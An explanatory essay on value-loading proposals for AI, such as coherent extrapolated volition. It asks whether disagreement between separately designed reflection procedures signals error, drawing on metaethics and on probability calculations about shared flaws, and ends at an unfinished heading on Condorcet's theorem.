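# Using disagreement between separately designed reflection procedures to detect errors

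## Reflection procedures and the proposal to compare several of them

People change their minds about what matters when they learn something new or get more time to think. A reflection procedure is a specified process that takes people's current values and beliefs and returns what they would value or judge after extended thought. Most procedures in the literature are idealized, meaning that they rely on hypothetical conditions, such as full information or unlimited time, and no institution carries them out.

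People are interested in such procedures because some choices could be irreversible. Unlike a bad tax, which voters can repeal, the goals of an AI system that controls most of the world's resources might be impossible to change, as might a division of other planets among the first settlers. If present values contain mistakes, as those of every earlier century seem to have done, such a choice could make the mistakes permanent.

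One response is to delay irreversible choices until after a long period of deliberation. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord popularized this idea, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first reduce the risk of its own destruction to a low level, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, arguing about what a good future contains before settling the large questions. Another response is to have a machine work out where such deliberation would lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this indirect normativity, in which the designer specifies a way of finding the right values rather than the values themselves. *Indirect decision theory*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics, gives a compact version. The AI should take the action with the highest expected utility, where the utility U(w) of a possible world w is how good the speaker would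 judge w to be after an idealized process of reflection. The difficulty is in specifying that idealized process.

Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to spell out what that phrase means. As *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes it, the design takes a mathematical model of a single human brain, specifies an environment in which the brain spends centuries reflecting on the nature of the good, and lets U be whatever utility function the brain comes up with. This defines U more or less precisely without giving a way to compute it, much as "the number of primes below some enormous number" does. Christiano claimed that, to his knowledge, this was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, though he did not think it an adequate answer to the problem of controlling AI.

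### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known reflection procedure is coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should begin by working out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. He wrote the paper for the Singularity Institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

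His starting example is Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, though the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is box A, but his volition, in the proposal's sense, is box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was. The "dynamic" is the process that gets from the decision to the volition by imagining an altered Fred. The alteration is tiny in the box example. To answer a question like "how should a powerful AI work?", Fred would need years of education and might reject much of what he now believes, and different possible Freds would arrive at different designs.

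Yudkowsky introduced three quantities, which he called ad hoc, to describe how shaky an extrapolation is. Spread is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things nobody can compute. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when Fred would not want the banana if he got it but would complain if he didn't get it. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the volition to the present Fred. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the answer became obvious in retrospect, and at long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

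In coherent extrapolated volition, coherence means strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. It depends on the strength and clarity of wishes as well as on how many people hold them, so a strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might cancel a weak, muddled preference of 60%. The AI should act only where wishes cohere, and it needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about. Yudkowsky's example is an 80% probability that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons no one alive could follow. He thought this a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If spread and muddle grow too large, the AI should leave the question pending rather than guess, and should call a programmer, suspend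 itself, or shut down.

The name has misled some readers into thinking that he expected everyone's wishes to fit together. He later explained, in a remark quoted on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, that the AI should act only on the coherent parts and keep acceptable options open elsewhere. In the 2004 text itself, he demoted the weighting rules from rules for the first step to possible rules for a world that people would live in afterwards, because using them in the first step might make it too hard to replace the programmers' design with a better one.

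### Disagreement inside a procedure and between procedures

These quantities all describe disagreement within one procedure. Spread and muddle describe a single person's extrapolation, and coherence compares the extrapolations of different people. The same dynamic produces every extrapolation, so a fault in it affects all of them, and they may still agree closely. Yudkowsky jokes that one could apply the label "volition-extrapolating dynamic" to a process that imagines Fred replaced by a potted plant and decodes the waving leaves. If that process used the same plant for each of six billion people, their extrapolations would cohere perfectly.

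Two procedures diverge when they give different answers to the same question. Suppose one procedure reports that 60% of extrapolated people favour some policy. That split is a finding about people and gives no reason to suspect an error. If a second procedure starts from the same people and reports 20%, the difference is a reason to examine the procedures.

Internal disagreement can give some warning of a bad design. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* contrasts two results. If people's extrapolated wishes differ over pizza toppings, the AI should leave toppings alone. If the algorithm finds no coherent sense in which people would want not to be killed by a machine that turns everything into paperclips, the designers have probably construed volition in a silly way. This warning works because everyone already knows roughly what the answer should be, so it would not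 help with a question on which thoughtful people have no settled expectation.

The 2004 text does discuss different ways of extrapolating. Yudkowsky thought that different acceptable starting definitions might lead to different stable end points or might all converge on essentially the same one, and that a CEV might survey the alternatives to see whether one stood out as best. If several remained, each optimal by its own criterion, he was content with any that made a nice place to live. He also allowed a small search. The process would extrapolate far enough for people's wishes to cohere. If they did not, it would try a different order of evaluation, and if that also failed, it would stop, because humankind would not seem to want anything.

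This search has a different purpose from error detection. The designers try a second dynamic only if the first returns nothing coherent, so they never learn whether the second would have returned a different coherent answer. Repeated attempts are also risky. Arbital warns that after a dozen attempts at defining CEV, the one that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. Yudkowsky would have allowed about three tries and thought sixteen far too many. Comparing procedures carries a similar risk, because a team that keeps revising one procedure until it matches another will learn little from the agreement.

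Arbital also describes a design in which one extrapolation checks another. The AI extrapolates the wishes of everyone on Earth, then those of only the people who contributed to the project, and uses the second result as a yes-or-no vote on the first. After a "no", it tries again without the parts of people's extrapolated wishes that would lead them to act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. After a second "no", it shuts down. The vote decides only whether the outcome is too horrible to allow, which is a lower bar than requiring the two extrapolations to match. Both extrapolations also use the same method, so an error in the method would affect both.

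### The missing answer key

The questions that people most want a reflection procedure to settle have no answer key, a trusted source of correct answers against which to score outputs. The procedure's answers to them therefore cannot be checked the way a clock can be checked against a radio time signal.

Yudkowsky considered appointing a Last Judge, a broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and decide only whether to go ahead or stop. But a good outcome might look bad to the judge. Much of the America of 2000 would have horrified an American of 1800, and Yudkowsky supposes that even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. An Arbital article gives the example of ancient Greeks who, as judges, would be dismayed by a future with no glorious deaths in combat. A judge could still reject an outcome as bad as a world of paperclips. On a contested moral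 question, though, the judge has only present-day opinion to go by, and people want the procedure because they do not fully trust present-day opinion. Yudkowsky, for example, expected that if he wrote a list of ten inalienable rights, he would get at least three wrong.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog describes Carl Shulman's plan for developers to build several superintelligent AIs that reason in different ways. They might differ, for example, in how much weight they give to intuitions and simple theories. The developers would score the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in mathematics, physical science or forecasting, then use the best performers' answers to questions that nobody can check. Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good habits for forecasting may not be good habits for ethics. If a correct moral view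 depends on starting from the right intuitions, accurate forecasts would not reveal which AIs have them.

### Three procedures and one question

If two clocks show different times, their owner can tell that at least one is wrong, even without knowing the correct time. The proposal to compare reflection procedures applies the same reasoning to values. Disagreement between procedures would indicate that at least one of them is wrong.

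Procedure A gives one person full information and unlimited time. It closely resembles Christiano's modelled brain. Procedure B simulates an assembly whose members mirror the population, and lets them hear evidence, debate and vote. Procedure C has advocates of rival moral theories bargain with each other. It resembles Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which, according to Arbital, a theory's advocates can use a large part of their limited influence on one decision that is very important under their theory.

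Small design choices can cause large errors in procedures like these. A 2023 note on Arbital describes a fault that Thomas Cederborg pointed out in the original parliamentary model. In that model, the bargainers compare any deal with a fallback in which one of them, chosen at random, becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of them sincerely want a hell for everybody else, and that this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Even if every other dictator would provide a good future, the fallback is worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to the rest. That is slightly worse than nothing, so they would give up everything to avoid it. Procedures A and B contain no such fallback, so if this fault distorted C's answer, that answer might well differ noticeably from theirs.

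All three procedures get the same question: is creating additional happy lives good in itself, apart from any benefit to people who exist anyway, such as the parents? Answering yes means that a world with more happy people is better for that reason, other things being equal. Someone may answer no because they think a life that never begins deprives nobody of anything. The answer would matter a great deal if humanity ever decides how many people should live on other planets. Suppose that A returns yes, B returns no, and C returns a qualified yes: extra lives count for something, but less than improvements to existing ones. These answers are invented, and nobody has run A, B or C.

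The proposal then has four steps:

1. Specify several procedures separately.
2. Run them apart, so that no procedure receives another's reasoning or results.
3. Put the same question to each and compare the answers.
4. Treat divergence as a reason to suspect an error in at least one of them.

These steps combine ideas that writers on reflection have mostly stated in passing. Bentham's Bulldog comes close to proposing all of them, in a post that reviews several ways to get AI systems to answer unverifiable philosophical questions. He recommends using a variety of these methods and trusting them where they converge, since similar answers from very different approaches would be evidence that they were tracking the truth. That covers the third step and the part of the fourth that concerns agreement. He does not treat divergence as a warning sign or set conditions for keeping the designs separate.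 His methods are also ways of building AIs that are good at philosophy, which is a broader class than reflection procedures. Results on how strongly agreement between fallible procedures supports their answers have to come from software reliability, statistics and philosophy of science, and applying those results to reflection needs its own defense.

An error signal is an observation that raises the probability that at least one procedure went wrong. If A answers yes and B answers no, this divergence may be an error signal, but it doesn't show which of the two erred. Agreement can also mislead. Suppose that all three procedures wrongly answer yes because their designers relied on the same books, which overrate large numbers. This reliance is a shared flaw, a defect in several procedures that tends to give them the same wrong answer. The result is a missed error, an error that produces no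 divergence because every procedure makes it.

The first of the four steps does not prevent this. Procedures are separately specified when their designers neither copied nor consulted the other designs, but two teams that have never met can still make the same mistake. Independent errors are a stricter condition, which requires that one procedure's failure on a question not change the probability that another fails on it.

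A false alarm occurs when procedures diverge although none of them made an error. This can happen because the procedures have different targets. A target is what a procedure is meant to find, which may be the moral truth or some particular person's considered values. If A's target is what this one woman values and B's is what the population values, yes and no can both be correct. Writers also disagree about the right target. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, find it far from obvious that AI systems should follow human preferences, given that some humans are sadists. Another possible cause is indeterminacy, which means that there is no single correct answer for a procedure to find. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any one procedure has a special claim to be the correct one. A third is path dependence, which means that the final answer depends on the order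 in which someone meets information, arguments or experiences. The woman in procedure A might end at yes if she hears the case for larger populations first and at no if she hears it last, without making a mistake in either case.

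## When disagreement between procedures implies that one is wrong

Two clocks can show different times and both be right, if one hangs in London and the other in Tokyo. The inference from disagreement to error works for two clocks in the same room because people take several things for granted about them. Writers on reflection usually leave the matching assumptions about procedures unstated. Written out, the argument has four premises:

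1. The procedures have the same target.
2. The target fixes one correct answer to the question.
3. The outputs answer that question in comparable terms.
4. The outputs conflict, meaning that they cannot all be correct.

When a question has only one correct answer and two procedures give conflicting answers, at least one of them is wrong, because correct answers would match. This holds however reliable the procedures are, and whether or not their designers worked separately.

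When disagreement implies an error, it shows only the minimum number of errors, not which outputs are wrong. Suppose five procedures estimate how much an extra happy life counts, compared with an equally large benefit to someone who already exists, and return 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 1. At most two of them can be right, so at least three are wrong. All five may be wrong, since the two that agree might have the same flaw.

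Deciding whether answers conflict also takes some care. C's qualified yes is compatible with A's yes, even though it looks like a halfway position between A's answer and B's no, because something can be good in itself and still count for less than something else. So either B is wrong, or A and C both are. If the question had been how much weight to give extra lives, A and C might have conflicted too.

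### Procedures with different targets

A, B and C receive the same sentence, but it can be read as three different questions: whether one woman would value additional happy lives, whether the public would judge them good after a debate, and what compromise advocates of rival theories would accept. The correct answer to the first question can be yes even if the correct answer to the second is no.

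C's target is especially different from the others. Suppose the bargain gives half the influence to a theory on which extra lives count fully and half to a theory on which they count for nothing. The advocates may agree to give extra lives half weight, which could be an excellent compromise even though every one of them thinks that figure is wrong. C could therefore work perfectly and still disagree with any procedure that aims at the truth.

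One remedy is to treat all three as instruments for finding the moral truth, just as a thermometer and a thermal camera both measure temperature. A's yes and B's no then conflict. But "wrong" now covers two kinds of failure. The simulation in A might misrepresent what the woman would value, perhaps because the modelled brain deteriorates after a few centuries. Or it might capture her values accurately, and she might be mistaken about morality. Engineers could fix the first problem by improving the simulation, but that would not correct her moral mistake.

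Another remedy is to apply all three procedures to the woman. B would become an assembly of copies of her who had each read different books, and C would become a bargain in which each theory's influence matched her confidence in it. Carlsmith discusses idealizations of both kinds. The comparison would then be fair, but its result would concern only her.

Aiming all three at the public is harder, because "what the public would value" is incomplete without a rule for combining people's views. If 60% mildly favour larger populations and 40% strongly oppose them, a majority vote would favour larger populations, but a rule that weights views by strength may oppose them. Designers who choose different rules have different targets, even if they all call their target the considered judgment of the public.

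On one view of moral language, someone who calls theft wrong is claiming that "we" would condemn it under ideal conditions. Two people are arguing about the same thing if their idealized judgments would converge, but if not, each may be right about a different thing. On this view, the designers of A and B could not confirm that they had a common target until they knew whether ideal reflection would lead to a common answer, which is part of what the comparison was meant to find out.

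### Truth that does not depend on anyone's attitudes

Whether a target determines one correct answer depends partly on what makes a moral claim correct. Strong moral realists believe that moral truths don't depend on what anyone thinks, or would think after reflection. If they are right, there is a fact about whether additional happy lives are good in themselves, and a procedure that contradicts it has made an error.

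The moral truth could still be somewhat vague. Some people are clearly bald although no exact number of hairs marks the boundary, and there might likewise be no exact answer to whether an extra life counts for 0.40 or 0.45 of an existing one. Small numerical differences between procedures would then not show that either is wrong. But if one procedure answered with a clear yes and the other with a clear no, they would still conflict in the way the clock comparison assumes.

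### Values that depend on idealized attitudes

Many people who doubt strong realism accept idealizing subjectivism, the view that something is valuable relative to a person if, and because, that person would have a certain attitude to it after some kind of idealization. The word "because" separates this view from realism. A realist can agree that a fully informed person would recognize what is valuable, but a subjectivist thinks the person's attitude makes it valuable.

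The view is appealing because it allows that people can be mistaken about their own values. Carlsmith gives the example of Alfred, who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is a simple robot with no feelings. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in that way. Another example is Harriet, who wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not want this. Correcting Alfred only requires giving him a fact, but correcting Harriet requires giving one of her desires priority over another.

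David Enoch asks why subjectivists should idealize at all, and he compares idealizing to maintaining a watch. Sobel (2009) quotes the comparison and replies to it in *Subjectivism and Idealization*. People who tell the time by a watch have good reason to keep it charged and clean, because the time does not depend on the watch and a better watch tracks it more closely. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be right, and nobody would have this reason to maintain it. Enoch concludes that the natural reason for idealizing is available only to people who believe in an independent truth, though he makes an exception for subjectivists who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value.

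If A's output makes something valuable for the woman, A cannot get her values wrong, because there is nothing for its output to match. If a second procedure's output also makes things valuable for her, disagreement between the two doesn't by itself show that either is wrong. To call either of them wrong, a subjectivist needs some reason to treat one procedure, or one family of procedures, as the standard.

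Sobel's reply provides part of such a reason. He describes a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers clean the taster's palate between samples, make sure the taster is equally hungry each time, and change the order so that leftover toothpaste does not spoil the first flavour. They have no prior view about which flavour should win. Their precautions make sense because there is a fact about what each flavour tastes like, and the taster's preference should respond to that fact. Sobel argues that idealization similarly gives people an accurate idea of what their options would be like. A desire based on a false picture is, in a sense, not a desire for the real option.

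A subjectivist who accepts this reply can treat some disagreements as a sign of error. Suppose B's assembly voted no because its briefing wrongly described life on other planets as lonely and short. The members were judging a future that was not one of the options, so B made a mistake by Sobel's standard. The reply does not help identify an error if A and B both describe the options accurately and still return different answers.

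It may also be impossible to describe whole lives accurately. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) called the full-information approach unworkable. One of his examples, which he recalls in the later article, is the first kiss. To compare all her possible first kisses, a person would have to experience each of them as someone who had never kissed anyone, and after one kiss she no longer could. In *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, Rosati (1995) examined the related ideal of a bird's-eye view over all the lives a person might lead, and she too doubted that anyone could have such a complete forecast. Sobel also worried, in a passage Murphy (1999) quotes, that the limits that idealization removes help to shape people's capacity to value things.

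These objections were aimed at theories of what is good for a person, but they also apply directly to procedure A, which is supposed to give the woman full information. If nobody can have full information, whoever builds A must decide which experiences to include, in what order, and how much she should forget between them. Two teams could both follow the specification, make these decisions differently, and get opposite answers to the population question.

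### Carlsmith's doubts about a privileged procedure

Idealizing subjectivism had been roughly Carlsmith's best guess about the nature of value. He questioned whether it could supply an authoritative standard because he doubted that any one procedure was privileged.

He begins with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote "maximize paperclips" in a particular slot in its software. They could make Clippy far more knowledgeable and then check the slot to see whether its goal had changed. He assumes that humans have no such slot. Their beliefs, feelings and habits of thought are tangled together, and the procedure is supposed to turn them into a definite set of values. If the procedure's output defines a person's values, nobody can check whether the procedure preserved them. Yet some processes must be unacceptable, since brain surgery could presumably produce someone who only wants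 to eat bricks.

It is hard to say where unacceptable influences on reflection begin. Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehoods or logical errors. An altruist may regard the novel as brainwashing before reading it but would regard it as a revelation afterward. If one procedure includes the novel and another leaves it out, they may give opposite answers, and there may be no further fact that shows which design was mistaken.

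Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing a procedure. The first is to use only facts about the world, for example by requiring full information. This would correct Alfred's mistake about the puppy, but it would not settle a conflict between two things someone cares about, or determine how much weight to give a simple theory against a strong intuition. The second is to add empathy, a calm mood or a particular voting rule, but a designer who does this has already made a value judgment. The third, suggested by Nick Beckstead, is to borrow the standards of reasoning that work in subjects with checkable answers. Carlsmith asks why standards that lead to the truth in physics should apply where there is no independent truth. Shulman's plan to select AIs by their scores on checkable questions would face the same difficulty if subjectivism were correct.

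Another way to choose a procedure is to use the one the person already favours. But people are often as torn about how to reflect as they are about what to value. This approach also puts their present opinions about reflection beyond criticism. Some people would choose a procedure that fixed their beliefs early and kept them ignorant forever, and most subjectivists would want to be able to call that a mistake.

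The remaining option is to use the procedure that the person would favour after idealization. This is circular, like defining the best voting system as the one that would win a vote held under the best voting system. A designer could instead ask only that a procedure be self-ratifying, meaning that a person who had gone through it would approve of it. Carlsmith thinks this test is far too easy to pass. Someone brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would probably be grateful for the brainwashing, because it led them to devote their life to paperclips. Similarly, the woman might endorse A after going through it and the assembly might endorse B, so their approval would not settle which procedure to trust.

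More checking does not solve the problem either. Suppose the standard is what ten copies of a person would want after a thousand years of thought, with another ten copies approving every step. Carlsmith wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years, or include more copies to check the checkers. Any stopping point seems arbitrary if the process is supposed to define the truth.

Path dependence makes divergence likely even when people agree on the design. In Carlsmith's everyday example, someone meets Suzy, who loves Stoic philosophy and is interested in cryptocurrency, moves to Delaware with her, reads Seneca and makes libertarian friends. Had this person met someone else, they would have come to hold different values. Carlsmith suggests that idealized reflection could be just as sensitive to order, even if the person eventually reads every book. The kind of moral parliament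 someone sets up might depend on the weather or what they ate for breakfast, and so might their later opinion about which setup was most representative.

His most elaborate example is a civilization of ghosts. He imagines a ghostly version of himself that has unlimited patience, can travel anywhere in space and time, and can replay history with changes. He then lets the ghost copy itself, talk to anyone who has lived or could live, create new people, and try out altered minds while other ghosts watch for trouble. It may build a parliament or a whole civilization. When it has finished, it reports what it values.

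Carlsmith hesitates to treat this report as the definition of what is valuable for him. He worries that civilizations with very similar starting points might reach very different conclusions, and that any choice of details would be arbitrary. He is more comfortable treating the ghosts as advisers. He would trust them readily at first, while he could follow their reasons, and less as they became strange to him. On this approach, if two ghost civilizations gave opposite answers to the population question, he would have conflicting advice, but the disagreement alone would not show that either was mistaken.

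These arguments show that procedures can disagree without any of them being wrong, but not how often this happens. Carlsmith's cases are thought experiments and everyday anecdotes. How often it happens is an empirical question that computer simulations of reflective equilibrium (the process of adjusting principles and intuitions until they fit) have only begun to address.

### Ideal selves in conflict and values partly chosen

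In another example from the philosophical literature, Greenie wants health, happiness, close relationships and interesting work, and she very strongly wants to protect the environment. By explicit stipulation, she could have full information and consistent desires, reason without mistakes, and become a conservationist in Rangat, in India's Andaman Islands, a marine biologist on a remote French island, a climate scientist in New York, or a banker in Brussels who invests in green technology. She could equally become an eco-terrorist with a great sense of purpose and many loyal friends. Of these ideal selves, the conservationist would still be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would despise the conservationist's small contribution.

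Greenie might try to break the tie by following the ideal self closest to her present self. But closeness could mean keeping the largest number of her desires, the strongest ones, or those she has held for longest. She also turned to ideal selves because her present self is poorly informed. Another solution is to have every ideal self vote by ranking the possible careers, which would probably favour one of the moderate lives. But Greenie could not work out the result of such a vote, and she might have no motivation to follow it if she did. The philosopher who devised the example prefers to let the actual Greenie choose which ideal self to trust, much as someone might appoint a trustee.

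If that is right, Greenie's values are partly chosen. Carlsmith reaches a similar position. When a friend worried that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the Harry Potter villain, Carlsmith replied that the friend could reject that self. Carlsmith thinks a fact about what someone would become under certain conditions is one more fact for that person to respond to. On matters still open to choice, no answer is correct until the person has chosen.

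A choice can create a new standard. Suppose humanity committed itself to the verdict of an assembly like B and specified every step, down to the random numbers that select the members. Two teams could then build the assembly separately. If one version returned yes and the other no, at least one team would have departed from the specification. This comparison is valid under realism, subjectivism or the view that values are partly chosen, because the specification fixes the answer, but it could not detect a bad specification.

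### Convergence and partial agreement

A subjectivist who wants to keep the error argument can hope that differences in design matter less as reflection continues, until every reasonable procedure returns the same result. Carlsmith accepts that this could happen. There would then be one correct answer for practical purposes, and a procedure that settled permanently on another would have gone wrong. But any procedure that people can actually run will stop early, so divergence might show only that the reflection was unfinished. Carlsmith also raises the possibility that every version of him would be captured by some idea on the way to full information, whatever precautions they took. They would all agree but might still be wrong, in some sense that a subjectivist would find hard to explain.

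Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, thinks that any moral realism with practical importance implies that philosophically sophisticated people would come to share a view after ideal reflection. A realist could reply that even excellent reasoners might miss a moral truth. But if Gloor is right, persistent disagreement between well-run procedures may mean either that one of them made an error or that there is no single answer. The more carefully reviewers have ruled out errors, the more seriously they should take the second possibility.

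A weaker form of the argument still works when the procedures agree only in part. Carlsmith expects that very few of his possible idealized selves would want to fill the universe with helium or eat as many bricks as possible. Even if they disagree about much else, he can conclude that devoting his resources to bricks would be a mistake. People who disagree about which voting system to adopt can likewise reject one under which everybody loses horribly.

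In such cases, the target fixes a range of acceptable answers instead of a single one. Suppose that any weight from 0.2 to 0.6 for extra lives is acceptable. Procedures that return 0.3 and 0.5 may both be correct. If they return 0.3 and 0.9, at least one is wrong, because the answers are 0.6 apart and the acceptable range is only 0.4 wide. We can detect this error without an answer key because we need to know only the width of the range, not its location. But someone has to estimate the width, and Carlsmith's arguments give little reason to expect it to be small on contested questions.

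Divergence is also useful to a subjectivist who does not regard it as an error. If A returns yes, B returns no, and both have run as intended, whoever chooses between them is deciding how many people will live on other planets, and should not present that choice as a technical detail.

Some people go further and argue that everyone should bet on convergence. They reason that if the procedures would converge, a person who sticks to their current convictions misses the right answer. If the procedures would not converge, no outcome is better than another, so deferring to reflection loses nothing. Gloor thinks this bet makes sense only for people whose values are still unsettled. He compares moral goals to athletic fitness, which may mean the ability to run a marathon or to sprint 100 metres. A committed marathon runner who learns that both are reasonable goals has made no mistake and doesn't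 need to start again. If a reflection procedure turned her into a sprinter, she would lose a goal that she finds worth caring about after thinking as well as she can. Convergence is attractive because it offers the same kind of goal.

Gloor's objection limits what anyone can demand of a person with firm convictions. If she is sure that extra lives have no value in themselves, and A and B both return yes, she has a reason to look for a mistake in her own thinking, but she is not irrational merely because she declines to defer. But confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has overlooked something. Many people in the past were confident about practices that almost everyone now condemns, and Gloor himself cites the moral blindness of earlier generations as a reason to stay open to reflection. His objection applies to people who understand their options well, and it is hard for anyone to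 know that they do.

### Correct answers on opposite sides of a threshold

Two procedures can address the same question, which has only one correct answer, and still disagree without either making a meaningful error, because of the form in which they report their results. Software engineers met this problem in N-version programming, where separate teams write versions of a program from one specification and another component compares the outputs. *The consistent comparison problem in N-version software* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1989) showed that when programs make decisions by comparing numbers of limited precision, nobody can guarantee that different versions will give consistent results.

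Suppose a controller must open a valve when the pressure exceeds 100 units. Two versions of the controller calculate the pressure by different valid methods and round off at different stages. The first gets 99.9999 and the second gets 100.0001. Both figures are well within the permitted error, but only the second version opens the valve. If we compare only the final outputs, "open" and "closed", the versions seem to disagree completely.

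Rounding does not solve this. If both versions round to the nearest whole number, they get 100 and agree, but 100.4999 and 100.5001 would round to 100 and 101, so the versions could still disagree at other pressures. No other rule would do better. Suppose a rule always gave the same verdict for two pressures within 0.001 of each other. Then 0 and 0.001 would get the same verdict, as would 0.001 and 0.002, and so on up to any pressure, so the valve would be always open or always closed. Any rule that opens the valve at some pressures and closes it at others must therefore give different verdicts to some pair of nearly equal pressures.

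The same thing can happen when a reflection procedure turns a matter of degree into a yes or no. If A returns yes whenever the woman is more than 50% confident, two builds of A might estimate her confidence at 49.9% and 50.1% and return opposite answers. Reporting the percentages would show that the builds almost agree.

That repair fails if the threshold comes early. Suppose B's assembly begins by voting on whether to hear from economists or philosophers. The economists win by one vote in one run and lose by one in another. The debates then develop differently, and final support for larger populations is 70% in one run and 35% in the other. This path dependence leaves the figures far apart, so reviewers would have to search the record of earlier votes to find where the runs diverged.

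Chance can produce divergence too. Suppose that 52% of the population would answer yes after full deliberation, and that B selects 501 people at random and takes a majority vote. Even if deliberation works perfectly, such an assembly returns yes only about 81% of the time, and two assemblies selected separately would disagree in about 30% of cases. The one that returned no would be wrong about the population, so the conclusion of the four-premise argument would hold. But reviewers would find no defect in its deliberations, because the error came from the random selection. A larger assembly would make this error less likely.

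Other outputs are hard to compare. A might return a ranking of possible worlds, B a share of the vote, and C an agreement to divide resources. Someone has to translate these into answers to the same question, and a careless translation can create a conflict or hide one. For instance, if the assembly voted against paying people to have more children, it may have objected to the cost without taking a position on whether extra lives are good.

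Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Its ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirror-like machines that compute something humans have no concept for. The best explanation it can give is that this thing is a bit like happiness and somewhat like abstract jazz. If a second enormous mind recommended a different world in equally untranslatable terms, humans could not tell whether the two recommendations conflicted.

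### The possible causes of divergence

When A and B return different answers to the population question, the cause may be any of the following, or several at once. Tests can partly distinguish these causes. For example, only some of them would make the answer change when the same procedure is run again.

- Error: a procedure missed the correct answer because of a fault in its design or operation, as when a false briefing led the assembly to reject a future that was not on offer.
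- Different targets: A reports on one woman and B on the public.
- Indeterminacy: the question is vague, or several procedures have an equal claim to settle it.
- Path dependence: an early one-vote result set the course of the assembly's debates, and the opposite result would have led it to A's answer.
- Chance: a random draw gave the assembly a few more opponents of larger populations than the public contains.
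- Incomparable outputs: the answers concern different questions, use concepts that nobody can translate, or fall just on either side of a threshold.

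## How much agreement and disagreement reveal about error

If reviewers have ruled out every cause of divergence except error, then whenever A and B diverge, at least one of them is wrong. Reviewers still need to know how many errors cause no divergence, and how far to trust an answer on which the procedures agree. A short calculation gives both figures, and it is easiest to follow if A and B answer many similar questions.

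### Two procedures with independent errors

Let each procedure be right on a proportion p of the questions, and let each question have k possible answers. Suppose that errors are independent and that a procedure that goes wrong is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 wrong answers. Both procedures are right with probability p². Both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², and in that case the second gives the same wrong answer as the first one time in k − 1. Adding the two ways of agreeing gives

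P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²/(k − 1).

Two fairly unreliable procedures can be a very good check on each other. With p = 0.7 and k = 10, both are right on 49% of questions, make the same mistake on 1%, and disagree on 50%. When they agree, they are right 98% of the time (49 out of 50). At least one of them errs on 51% of questions, and disagreement reveals 98% of those cases (50 out of 51).

The check is weaker for yes/no questions, such as the population question, because two procedures that are both wrong must give the same answer. With k = 2, they agree on 58% of questions and are right in 84% of those cases. They disagree in 82% of the cases where at least one is wrong. Designers could instead ask how much weight extra lives deserve, from 0 to 1 to the nearest tenth. This allows eleven answers, so two wrong procedures would agree less often. But the wrong answers would probably not be equally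 likely, since a faulty procedure may be especially prone to return 0 or 1. Such clustering makes agreement on a wrong answer more common than the formula implies. If half of all errors in the ten-answer example fell on one wrong answer and the rest were spread evenly, the procedures would be right in 95% of the cases where they agree, instead of 98%.

The number of possible answers matters even more when the procedures are poor. If two procedures are each right only 30% of the time, the answer they agree on is still right 62% of the time on a ten-answer question, because two wrong answers will usually differ. On a yes/no question, the answer they agree on is right only 16% of the time.

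Disagreement also changes how much to trust each procedure. When A and B disagree on a yes/no question, exactly one of them is right, so if each has a prior probability p = 0.7 of being right, that probability falls to 50%. On a question with ten possible answers, it falls to 42% for each, and there is a 16% chance that neither is right.

### A flaw that both procedures share

Now suppose that the designers of A and B relied on the same misleading books, so both procedures give the same wrong answer on 20% of questions. On the other 80%, their errors are independent and each procedure is right 87.5% of the time. Each procedure's overall accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.7, so a reviewer who scored A alone against the answer key would notice no change.

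| 1,000 questions with ten possible answers | Independent errors | Shared flaw on 20% of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 490 | 613 |
| Same wrong answer | 10 | 201 |
| Different answers | 500 | 186 |
| Share of agreements that are right | 98% | 75% |
| Share of error cases that divergence exposes | 98% | 48% |

Divergence falls from 50% to 19%, although neither procedure has improved, because mistakes that used to fall on different questions now fall on the same ones. The two procedures are now both right on the same question more often, which is a gain. But when one is wrong, the other is much more likely to be wrong too, and a quarter of their agreements are now mistakes.

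Reviewers without an answer key see only that the procedures agree on 81% of questions instead of 50%. If they assume the procedures err independently, they will conclude that each is right about 90% of the time. Higher agreement can also hide a larger share of errors when a component really does improve. In a network-security test reported in *Harnessing Disagreement*, McDonnell, Singh and colleagues (2026) strengthened one of two classifiers. Disagreement fell from 15.3% to 13.8%, but the share of the system's errors that occurred when the classifiers agreed rose from 55.5% to 57.2%.

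### Majority votes and Condorcet's theorem

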